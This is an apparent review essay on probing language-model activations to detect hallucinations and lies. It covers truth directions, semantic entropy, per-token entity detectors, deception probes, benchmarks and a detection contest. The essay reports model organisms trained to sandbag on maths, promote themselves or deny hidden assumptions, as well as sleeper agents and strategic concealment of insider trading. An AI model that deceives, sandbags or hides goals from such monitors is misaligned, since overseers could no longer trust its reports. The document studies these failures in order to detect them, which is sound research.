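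The small model memorised individual facts within a few steps and much later began to separate true from false along a line, which then lowered its loss. This order makes sense because a model can't detect a wrong fact before it has stored the right one. Ravfogel and colleagues also found supporting evidence in full-sized pretrained models.

They describe this as one possible route, and real text may offer others. If it is the main one, truth probes may be limited in what they can find. The model benefits from representing whether a text is the sort that contains errors. A misconception that careful writers share appears in otherwise accurate texts, so training would give a model little reason to mark it as false. A probe for this direction would then behave more like the ELK report's human simulator than its direct translator. The small model can't be used to test this, because the errors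 in its artificial text never come from reliable sources.

### One direction or many?

Hallucination researchers also asked whether there is a universal truth direction. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues noted that detectors based on hidden states often fail on data unlike their training data. They trained probes on more than 40 datasets to test whether a single boundary could separate a model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones.

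Results since then seem to conflict. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked well on logical combinations, question answering and facts supplied in the prompt. It also found that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated. Where a direction exists, a simple supervised probe can find it. If this is right, the models caused some of the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann blamed on the probes. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, report that the directions for different tasks are at right angles to each other.

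Right angles between two truth directions are weaker evidence against a shared direction than they appear. In Bürger's formula, the affirmative direction t_G + t_P and the negated direction t_G − t_P are at right angles when t_G and t_P are equally long. A probe trained on either is then useless on the other, even though both contain t_G. Two tasks could likewise share a truth feature that is small compared with the features specific to each.

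The opposite mistake is to conclude that tasks share a truth feature because one probe trained on all of them succeeds. A model might have one feature for truth in geography and another for truth in arithmetic, each inactive on the other subject. Adding the two directions would give a probe that works on both subjects, even though the model has no general truth feature. Such a probe should fail on a subject left out of its training.

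The assumption that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line may be wrong. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate "is true" and "is false" directions in 16 models. The two directions did not have a cosine similarity of −1, as exact opposites would. Their effective rank, which is 1 if two directions lie on a single line and 2 if they are fully independent, was 1.93 for the probe that generalised better. A low score for truth therefore need not mean that a model represents the statement as false.

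The most useful attempt to reconcile these findings is *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which proposes that models contain truth directions of varying generality. It tests probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), on honesty benchmarks, and on two kinds of lying, including sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes transferred well between most of these but failed on both kinds of lying. A probe trained on all of them together performed well. The paper then examined what this probe had found by erasing directions from the activations, which isolated some directions that worked in every domain, some that worked in several, and some that worked in only one.

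They could also predict where a probe would fail. A measure of the angle between two probes, adjusted for how widely activations vary in each direction, explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains. The measure requires a probe for each domain, so it can't be computed without labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

The format of the text also matters. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones, which a monitor would mostly have to read. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* finds that the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant moves sycophantic lying further from the other kinds of truth. A probe fitted to plain facts may therefore work worst on a kind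 of lie that assistants have an incentive to tell.

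## Hallucination detectors built on hidden states

By 2024 several groups had found that a model's hidden states differ when it gets something wrong. For example, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) reported in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* that LLaMA's hidden states differ between genuine and fabricated answers. Hallucination detection was becoming a field with its own benchmarks and competing methods, and researchers turned to harder questions, such as what these differences consist of and whether a detector trained on quiz questions works on anything else.

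### Semantic entropy

One way to detect hallucinations needs no access to hidden states. A researcher asks the model the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree, as Kadavath and colleagues had done in 2022. The difficulty is that a model can word one answer in many ways, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" look like disagreement to a program that compares texts. In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar (who also led the critique of CCS) introduced semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between meanings instead. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, use this version:

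1. Sample ten answers from the model, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A second language model judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Find the share p of the answers in each group, and compute

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia, and six answers mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. Ten answers that all meant Canberra would give 0, however the model worded them, and ten different cities would give ln 10, or 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. Semantic entropy measures confidence, so it misses any false answer that the model gives consistently. For example, ten answers of "Sydney" would also give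 0.

It also takes five to ten times as much computation as writing one answer, because it samples five to ten. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) cut the number of samples needed for the same performance by 41% on average. Kossen and colleagues needed multiple samples only in training. For each training question, they saved a hidden state from one ordinary answer, then sampled ten more answers and labelled their entropy high or low. They trained a linear probe to predict that label from the hidden state. Training the probe doesn't require knowing the right answers, and once trained it needs only one answer from the model. It worked almost as well on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

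The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. Some of the highest scores, from Llama 2 7B on a set of biomedical questions, are probably due largely to a confounder. Many of those questions ask for a yes or a no, which limits how much the model's answers can vary, so a probe could score well just by detecting that type of question. In a more convincing test, the researchers put a passage containing the answer before each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's output also fell, although its training data had included no such passages.

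On familiar tasks, the entropy probes detected hallucinations about as well as probes trained on correct and incorrect answers. On new tasks, the entropy probes did better in all six comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either kind of probe. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world. A probe trained on correctness may also learn which subjects a model is good at, which is little help on a new task.

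They describe their method as perhaps the best unsupervised one, given the problems with CCS. It works without labels, but only because it detects confidence rather than truth. In the SmartVault, the predictor might be fully confident that the diamond is gone, so a measure of uncertainty would be useless.

### The words that carry the signal

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues asked which token's hidden state a probe should use. Earlier detectors mostly used the last token of an answer. But a chatbot asked for the capital of Connecticut may reply that it is Hartford, an iconic city, and then continue writing. By the last token, the model may be processing something other than the capital's name. Yonatan Belinkov, whose review had brought together the linguists' criticisms of probing, was one of the paper's co-authors.

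They let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets freely, and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was right. They defined the "exact answer" as the tokens that would change the answer's correctness if someone altered them, here "Hartford". These are the AUROCs for Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia, on arithmetic, and on Winobias, which asks which of two people a pronoun refers to:

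| Source of the score | Trivia | Winobias | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's lowest output score for a token in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe on the last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe on the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe on the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The signal was strong just after the question, faded as the model wrote, and peaked at the exact answer. Much of the early signal probably reflects how likely the model is to get such a question right, as P(IK) did. The later peak must include something about the particular answer. But hidden states did not always add much beyond token probabilities. For the base version of Mistral 7B on trivia, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84, while the lowest token probability in the exact answer had an AUROC of 0.85.

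Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the others. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, which is weak evidence for a general truth signal because the researchers reversed any AUROC below 0.5. Even with this adjustment, the probes rarely beat the model's own output scores. They transferred well only between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several notions of truth, each tied to a skill. Together with Kossen and colleagues' results, this suggests that much of what transfers between tasks is the model's confidence.

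They also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. A probe could identify questions on which the model would give many different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. It was much worse at identifying questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer, scoring 0.59 to 0.67.

In their last experiment, Orgad and colleagues had the probe choose whichever of the 30 answers it rated most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy on all three tasks. The gain was small where the model was usually right, but reached 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model was usually wrong or varied between two answers. They infer that a model can encode the right answer and still write a wrong one. This is a fair claim about what information the model contains, but it doesn't establish that the model believes the answer the probe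 picks, because the probe learned which patterns to rate highly from thousands of labelled answers.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

A doctor or lawyer who uses a chatbot may get several paragraphs in which most names, dates and citations are real and a few are not. A single score for the whole reply doesn't show which ones are false. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) therefore trained probes that score every token as the model produces it.

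Getting labels was the hard part. The researchers collected more than 20,000 prompts that call for detailed answers, including biographies, legal cases and requests for references. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for the names, dates and citations in a sample of the answers and marked each one as supported or not. If it found too little information to decide, the researchers counted the item as hallucinated. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. In a test with errors planted in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

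The probe itself is the usual linear one, applied to each token. Training it raises a problem that single statements don't have. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, and it makes no sense to punish the probe for a low score on "born". Obeso and colleagues therefore start by training on every token and gradually shift to a loss that looks only at the highest score within each item:

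loss = −ln(max p) if the item is invented

loss = −ln(1 − max p) if the item is real

If the tokens of an item score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the item is invented and 2.30 when it is real. One high-scoring token is enough to flag an item as invented, so the loss on a real item is low only if all its tokens score low.

They also trained a stronger version with LoRA, a technique that adds a small set of trainable weights to the model. Like P(IK), this version is not strictly a probe, because the training changes the hidden states it reads. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

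| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA version | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The detectors had not been trained on medical or mathematical questions, and mathematical answers contain few names that a model could invent, so the probes had evidently learned something broader than their labels. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, however, the linear probe did slightly worse on trivia than a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about each next token (AUROC 0.92 against 0.94), and it only matched semantic entropy on mathematics, at 0.85. It was clearly better on long answers. Probes trained on long answers also lost less than 0.05 in AUROC on trivia, while probes trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers.

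A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the real items, the LoRA version catches 72% of the invented ones in long factual answers. A reply with 40 correct names and dates would then contain about four false alarms. Obeso and colleagues also had the model stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score got too high. On a set of hard factual questions, this could substantially reduce hallucinations, but only with the loss of about half of the correct answers. They judge the method too unreliable for real products.

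Another weakness they name is that many errors connect real things wrongly, as when a model gives a real person the wrong employer. Such a sentence contains no invented name to flag.

### Recall or truth?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this weakness is fundamental. A model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer Chicago because the two names appear together so often in its training text. It produces this error the same way it produces a correct answer, by recalling something strongly associated with Obama. If hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, they should look similar for this error and a correct answer, but different for a guess about someone absent from its training text.

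To test this, they gave two models 12,293 unfinished sentences about people, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Each sentence was missing a father, mother, spouse or date of birth. To estimate how much each wrong answer depended on the person's name, they blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how far its predictions for the next word shifted. They called the error an associated hallucination if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated one otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

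They trained separate detectors to tell correct answers from each type of error. The AUROCs for Llama were:

| Detector reads | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| How popular the person's Wikipedia page is | 0.48 | 0.87 |

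Page views did almost as well as the hidden states on unassociated errors, although they contain no information about the model. A detector can therefore appear to work well by identifying obscure people. Checking whether several sampled answers agreed did little better on associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.62.

Training the model to decline gave a similar result. After learning to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of the questions that led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly. Associated errors are also more common for well-known people, making up 14% of all answers in the most popular group and 1% in the least popular.

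The objection is serious, but the evidence for it has gaps. Cheang and colleagues selected the associated errors for their strong dependence on the name, so attention to the name unsurprisingly can't separate them from correct answers. They acknowledge this, and point out that the other hidden states overlap too. Some correct answers must also fall below the average shift, so the border between the two types of error is somewhat arbitrary. All the sentences are about family members and birthdays, and both models are small.

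Their last-token probe also seems to read only the final layer at the end of the prompt, before the model has written its answer. Orgad and colleagues had found a considerably stronger signal at the answer itself, usually in middle to later layers. Even so, the probe scored 0.69 on associated errors, compared with 0.49 for the answer's probability, so the hidden state contained some information about correctness beyond confidence.

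Earlier work partly answers the objection. Marks and Tegmark's truth probes kept working on negated statements, where the likely ending is usually the false one, so those probes were not simply detecting familiar associations. But Marks and Tegmark tested facts the models almost certainly knew. A model that has learned only the wrong association may have no knowledge of the error for a probe to find. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting results for the two types of error separately and adding outside fact-checking, and both seem sensible.

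### Reading another model's mistakes

Orgad and colleagues' title expresses a natural interpretation of all these detectors, that the model knows more than it reveals. One way to test this is to have a different model read the text. If a probe on the second model works as well as a probe on the model that wrote the text, its success can't depend on anything the writing model knew.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) did the first half of this test in *Grounding Probes*. They wanted to detect when a model that answers from retrieved passages makes claims the passages don't support. A second model, the observer, read the passages, the question and the finished answer without generating any text. The researchers averaged its middle-layer activations over the answer's tokens, reduced the average to 512 numbers, and trained a linear probe on 15,090 human-labelled answers. When they used the full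 activations and default settings instead, the probe nearly memorised its training data and scored only 0.79 to 0.85 on new answers.

Four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89 on 2,700 test answers from six other models. The largest observer's score ranged from 0.81 on GPT-4's answers to 0.92 on Llama 2 13B's. Leaving one of those six models' answers out of the training data made almost no difference. Asking the observers directly whether any part of an answer lacked support gave much lower AUROCs, between 0.42 and 0.73. The researchers tried only one wording of that question, and a score below 0.5 suggests that this wording worked badly for at least one observer.

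They were not aware of anyone who had probed a separate model before, but Obeso and colleagues had done so in 2025. The AUROC of their LoRA detectors usually fell by no more than 0.02 to 0.04 when the detectors were applied to another model's answers instead of their own model's. Azaria and Mitchell's main experiment also had a model read sentences it had not written. Aiersilan's *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) did the same, and its linear probes scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on four benchmarks that supplied both the true and the false answers. Detectors based on sampling scored no better than 0.54 there, but they were not given the supplied answers, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

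Of these results, Obeso and colleagues' is the most damaging to the idea that a model knows when its own output is wrong. Recognising an invented citation takes some knowledge of the world, whereas an observer can check an answer against passages just by reading carefully. If Llama can flag a name that Mistral made up nearly as well as Mistral can, most of the signal is probably something any model trained on enough text could detect, such as an unfamiliar name where a familiar one should be. Kadavath and colleagues found much the same in 2022, when one model could predict most of what another knew.

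These results don't show that the author model fails to represent its own mistakes, because it and the observer model may both represent the same error. To measure what information only the author model has, researchers would have to run matched probes on both models for the same answers. Rathmayr and colleagues did not probe the author model.

### What these papers build on

None of the five main studies, by Kossen, Orgad, Obeso, Cheang, Rathmayr and their colleagues, cites the ELK report. Kossen's and Orgad's teams cite CCS as one of several earlier probes, and every team except Obeso's cites SAPLMA. For the probe itself, Obeso's and Rathmayr's teams cite Alain and Bengio, and Orgad's team cites Belinkov's review. The teams give practical reasons for their work, such as errors in medical and legal advice.

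The funding is more mixed. Orgad and colleagues had an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, among other support. Two members of Obeso's team worked within MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, with support from the Long-Term Future Fund, and a third was an Anthropic fellow. People who worry about advanced AI therefore paid for some of this research, although its questions came mostly from the study of hallucination.

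### Why a hallucination detector is not a lie detector

A lie contradicts what the model believes, but the labels in these studies don't record belief. Claude's web search gives the same label to a guessed citation and a deliberately invented one, so a detector trained on those labels would not learn to separate them.

A detector trained on hallucinations might also miss deliberate lies. Most of the errors in its training data come from ignorance, and much of what the probes detect is doubt. A model told to say that Sydney is the capital of Australia could give that answer ten times out of ten. The semantic entropy of its answers would be 0, even if it represented Canberra as the right answer throughout. Only tests on deliberate lies can settle whether probes trained on honest mistakes respond to them.

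Associated errors create the opposite problem. Suppose a model names the same wrong man as a celebrity's father every time it is asked. Under the test von Klinski and colleagues use, this consistent answer counts as the model's belief. A hallucination detector should flag the answer, but a lie detector should not, because the model is saying what it believes. Cheang and colleagues' result is therefore a failure for hallucination detection but could be correct behaviour for lie detection.

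An observer model that reads only another model's text also cannot detect a false statement when the evidence is in the other model's activations. Cooney and colleagues' model, for example, assumed that its user was a woman and then denied having assumed anything.

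## Deception probes and how they have been tested

A model that denies having guessed its user's gender can write the same words whether or not it is lying, so a detector needs information from inside the model. Many researchers now train such detectors on honest and deceptive behaviour instead of true and false statements. In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave on a particular cue. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, applied probes to strategic lies such as concealing insider trading.

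### Training on the intention to lie

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' best-known probe was trained on data in which each fact follows an honest instruction and also a dishonest one, almost the same data that Zou and colleagues used for their honesty direction. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that the probe is a logistic regression trained to predict which instruction the model received. Its training data leaves out the last five tokens of each fact, so a sentence ends at about "The blue whale is the", before it is true or false. To score a new reply, researchers average the probe's scores over the reply's tokens.

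According to Natarajan and colleagues, this probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on evaluations (sandbagging). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The threshold should be the level that 1% of ordinary replies exceed, but the code used the level that 1% of tokens exceed. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies in a role-playing test.

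The corrected threshold should have been lower and caught more lies, since averages vary less than the scores that go into them. A few short replies with high averages could explain why this didn't happen, because they contribute few tokens but count as much as any other reply.

A different approach needs no activations. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, let the suspect model answer and then ask it yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the answer. In Cooney and colleagues' version there are 50 questions, and each one gives a number:

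log p(yes) − log p(no)

A logistic classifier then predicts from the 50 numbers whether the earlier answer was a lie. This can work only if having just lied changes how a model responds to unrelated questions. It evidently does to some extent, since the classifier in the original study had an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal.

### What eight probes learned from

Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt eight earlier probes in September 2026 and tested them on the same models. They also adapted one of the eight to chat, which makes nine sets of training data:

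- Plain facts: true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, with their negations, as in the work of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues.
- Facts in chat: the same statements, placed as the assistant's reply to a request for a fact. This is the adapted version, and it reads the marker that ends the reply.
- Honesty instructions (PCA): Zou and colleagues' true scientific facts, each after an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be untruthful.
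- Honesty instructions (regression): Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, with nearly the same data.
- Role-play: short scenarios, also from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.
- "Did you lie?": answers about the locations of cities from a model told to be honest or to lie, followed by the question of whether it lied. Cooney and colleagues designed this probe, which reads the model's yes or no.
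- DolusChat: about 65,000 pairs of truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, created this dataset to test whether training with a lie detector makes a model more honest or better at evading the detector.
- "Are you a helpful AI?": a single pair of answers, "yes" and "no", from MacDiarmid and colleagues.
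- "Are you being deceptive?": another single pair, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They reversed the direction because that worked better.

### Flat-earthers and square brackets

The main test uses 15 personas whose beliefs conflict with reality, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered about 100 yes-or-no questions for each persona, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant. After an automatic filter and a check by hand, 8,916 answers remained.

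A detector could pass this test just by recognising the persona prompt, because every false answer follows one and no true answer does. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the true and false answers follow the same persona prompt. In one transcript, a "staunch conspiracy theorist" says that the Moon landing was real, and in another the same character says that the government faked it.

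Under such a prompt, the true answer is also less likely, contradicts the persona and disobeys the instruction to play the role. Three smaller tests examine these confounders separately:

- Likelihood: earlier examples and a scoring rule make the false answer more probable than the true one.
- Persona belief: the prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the model free to disagree with her.
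- Compliance: the prompt demands a number in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 breaks the rule, "(13)", and the false one follows it, "[11]".

These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Facts in chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
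| Honesty instructions (PCA) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honesty instructions (regression) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
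| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most probes did well when truthful and dishonest answers followed separate prompts, but several failed when both followed the same prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' honesty-instruction probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. This is unsurprising, because its training examples differed only in their instructions. The facts-in-chat probe fell only from 0.899 to 0.885, and the DolusChat probe was about as stable. Truthful and dishonest replies in DolusChat share a prompt, so a probe trained on them can't learn to rely on the prompt.

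The "Did you lie?" probe fell furthest, to 0.328, which means it tended to rank the true answers as more likely to be lies than the false ones. This score may overstate the failure, because if the model has taken on the conspiracy theorist's beliefs, saying that the Moon landing was real is a lie by those beliefs. In a control experiment that fits this interpretation, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers under the ordinary assistant prompt, and the same probe scored 0.991. They count its result under the persona prompt as a failure because they define lies by the assistant's beliefs. Cooney and colleagues might not count it as a failure, because they allow that a model may sincerely adopt a role.

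Every earlier probe except the one with the reversed direction did worse than chance on the compliance test. This suggests that the probes give higher honesty scores to answers that follow an instruction, so a true answer that breaks the instruction gets a low score.

But compliance can't explain all the failures under persona prompts. The facts-in-chat and DolusChat probes scored 0.105 and 0.032 on the compliance test, yet they still worked under the shared persona prompt, where answering truthfully also means disobeying an instruction. On Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but scored only 0.171 under the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain.

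### Removing the compliance confounder

The new probe is still linear and is trained on the facts in chat, statements about the symbols of chemical elements, and "forced-opposite" questions. In one of these questions, the system prompt tells the model to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers supply both answers and label "Yes" as honest because it is correct, although the model assigns "No" a probability of over 99%.

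A simplified model shows why this helps. Suppose an activation is

a = m + τ t + c k

where m is the average activation, t is the truth direction and k a compliance direction. τ is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and c is 1 for an answer that obeys the instruction and −1 for one that doesn't. When the instruction is to state a fact, only true statements obey it, so c = τ. A probe with weights w then gives the score

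w · (a − m) = τ (w · t + w · k)

If w · t = 1 and w · k = 2, the training score is 3τ and the probe makes no mistakes. In the bracket test, c = −τ, so the score becomes τ(1 − 2) = −τ and the probe gets every answer wrong.

In the forced-opposite questions, c is also −τ. The probe classifies both kinds of example correctly only if w · t + w · k and w · t − w · k are both positive, so w · t must be larger than the absolute value of w · k. Such a probe also passes the bracket test if both kinds of instruction involve the same compliance direction.

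The perfect scores on the confounder tests are weak evidence that the new probe is reliable, since its designers chose the training data to remove those confounders. Its score of 0.976 under the shared persona prompt is stronger evidence, because the training data contain no personas. The probe did equally well when the researchers left out the chemical elements and used forced-opposite questions about cities and translations, so the new topic was not responsible for its performance. Reading the end-of-reply marker instead of the statement's last token also raised the plain-facts probe's score from 0.628 to 0.900 with separate prompts.

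The result is weaker in some cases. Under the shared prompt, the new probe averaged 0.900 on Gemma 3 but only 0.693 for that model's British wizard from the Harry Potter books. The facts-in-chat probe was very stable on Llama but scored 0.215 on Gemma 4.

### Lies trained into a model

A model prompted to lie may differ from one that learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on both. For prompted lies, they used 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying, with trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

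For trained lies, the researchers made 13 model organisms from two versions of Qwen, covering seven kinds of hidden behaviour. Some assume a gender or fabricate citations, one kind deliberately does badly at maths questions in English, and another subtly promotes itself over rival models. All of them reason openly about the behaviour but deny it in their replies. The researchers removed replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also checked that some of the beliefs affected new tasks. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions.

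The figures below compare prompted lies with trained ones on the same base models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels as honest, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
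| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

AUROC fell much less than balanced accuracy for the two probes, so the threshold is part of their problem. The researchers set it to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. A detector that flags 5% of the lies and 1% of the honest answers at that threshold has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, however well its scores separate the two. A better threshold would help, but choosing one requires examples of the kind of lie being tested.

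The two probes also fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the gender behaviour instead of training the model to show it, the honesty-instruction probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it evidently doesn't work on this type of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the training had weakened that probe.

The best detector on the trained lies was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read each model's reasoning and reply and had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The judge had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. It depended on having that reasoning to read. On the prompted lies from Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason before it replies, the judge scored 0.53 and the honesty-instruction probe scored 0.84.

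### Liars' Bench and a lie-detection contest

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in November 2025 to test whether detectors work on more than one kind of lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai used four of the benchmark's datasets in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026). In these datasets, models claim to be human, deny knowing the user's gender, choose wrong answers to dangerous questions, or deny knowing how to do something dangerous.

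Six kinds of probe, trained on other data, averaged AUROCs of only 0.41 to 0.48 on Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Most scored below 0.20 on denials of dangerous knowledge, which means they usually ranked the lies as more honest than the honest replies. Probes trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93, so the activations contain enough information to separate lies from honest replies within each dataset. But that information may not be about lying, since a probe trained only on denials of knowing someone's gender could just learn to recognize denials.

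Some of the labels are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the dangerous multiple-choice questions for Llama 3.3 70B, and the checking model disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the samples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. Even a perfect detector would score badly against such labels. This may be why even the probes trained within that dataset scored only 0.75 to 0.82 in Moustafa and colleagues' experiment, their lowest result.

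Cadenza Labs, which created Liars' Bench, also helped to run *Aletheia's Quest*, a July 2026 contest that offered $50,000 in prizes for detectors that work across different models and kinds of lie. EleutherAI, which led for most of the month, published the scores of the organisers' baseline methods on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The three probes averaged AUROCs of 0.565, 0.632 and 0.644 over both datasets and three families of models. A small language model that judged the conversations from their text alone averaged 0.758, but it scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Iris and only 0.53 to 0.61 on Notus.

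EleutherAI improved the judge by splitting its task into steps. The judge first answers the user's question itself, without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrites the reply as a list of factual claims and decides whether any are false or misleading. This raised the average to 0.926, and adding signals from inside the suspect model raised it to 0.945. On the last day, a rival team reached about 0.95 and 0.97. Teams could submit a new version every half hour, so these scores are probably somewhat inflated.

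Much of this success may come from checking facts. To test this, EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 always got right and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired all 120 with the same reply, that the model didn't know the answer. The reply is a lie only for the first 60. Three judges still separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. The judge's own ability to answer a question predicted which replies were lies even better, with an AUROC of 0.82. The judges apparently used their own knowledge to estimate which questions Gemma could answer, much as the wording of a question had been enough to predict BlenderBot's mistakes in 2020. That works for trivia, but it wouldn't reveal a hidden goal or a fact that only the tested model has learned.

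### Larger training sets and specialised probes

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported the most favourable results in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, split equally between lies and honest replies. Most of the lies contradict something earlier in the conversation, so they can be labelled from the transcript alone. In a typical example, the user asks whether the assistant's previous answer was accurate. Replying "yes" is a lie only if that answer was false, so a probe can't succeed just by learning to recognise the word.

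Some of their probes average the scores of linear classifiers from several layers. The largest probe is a small neural network that combines information across layers and tokens. To score a reply, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". If a strange topic raises both scores equally, the difference doesn't change.

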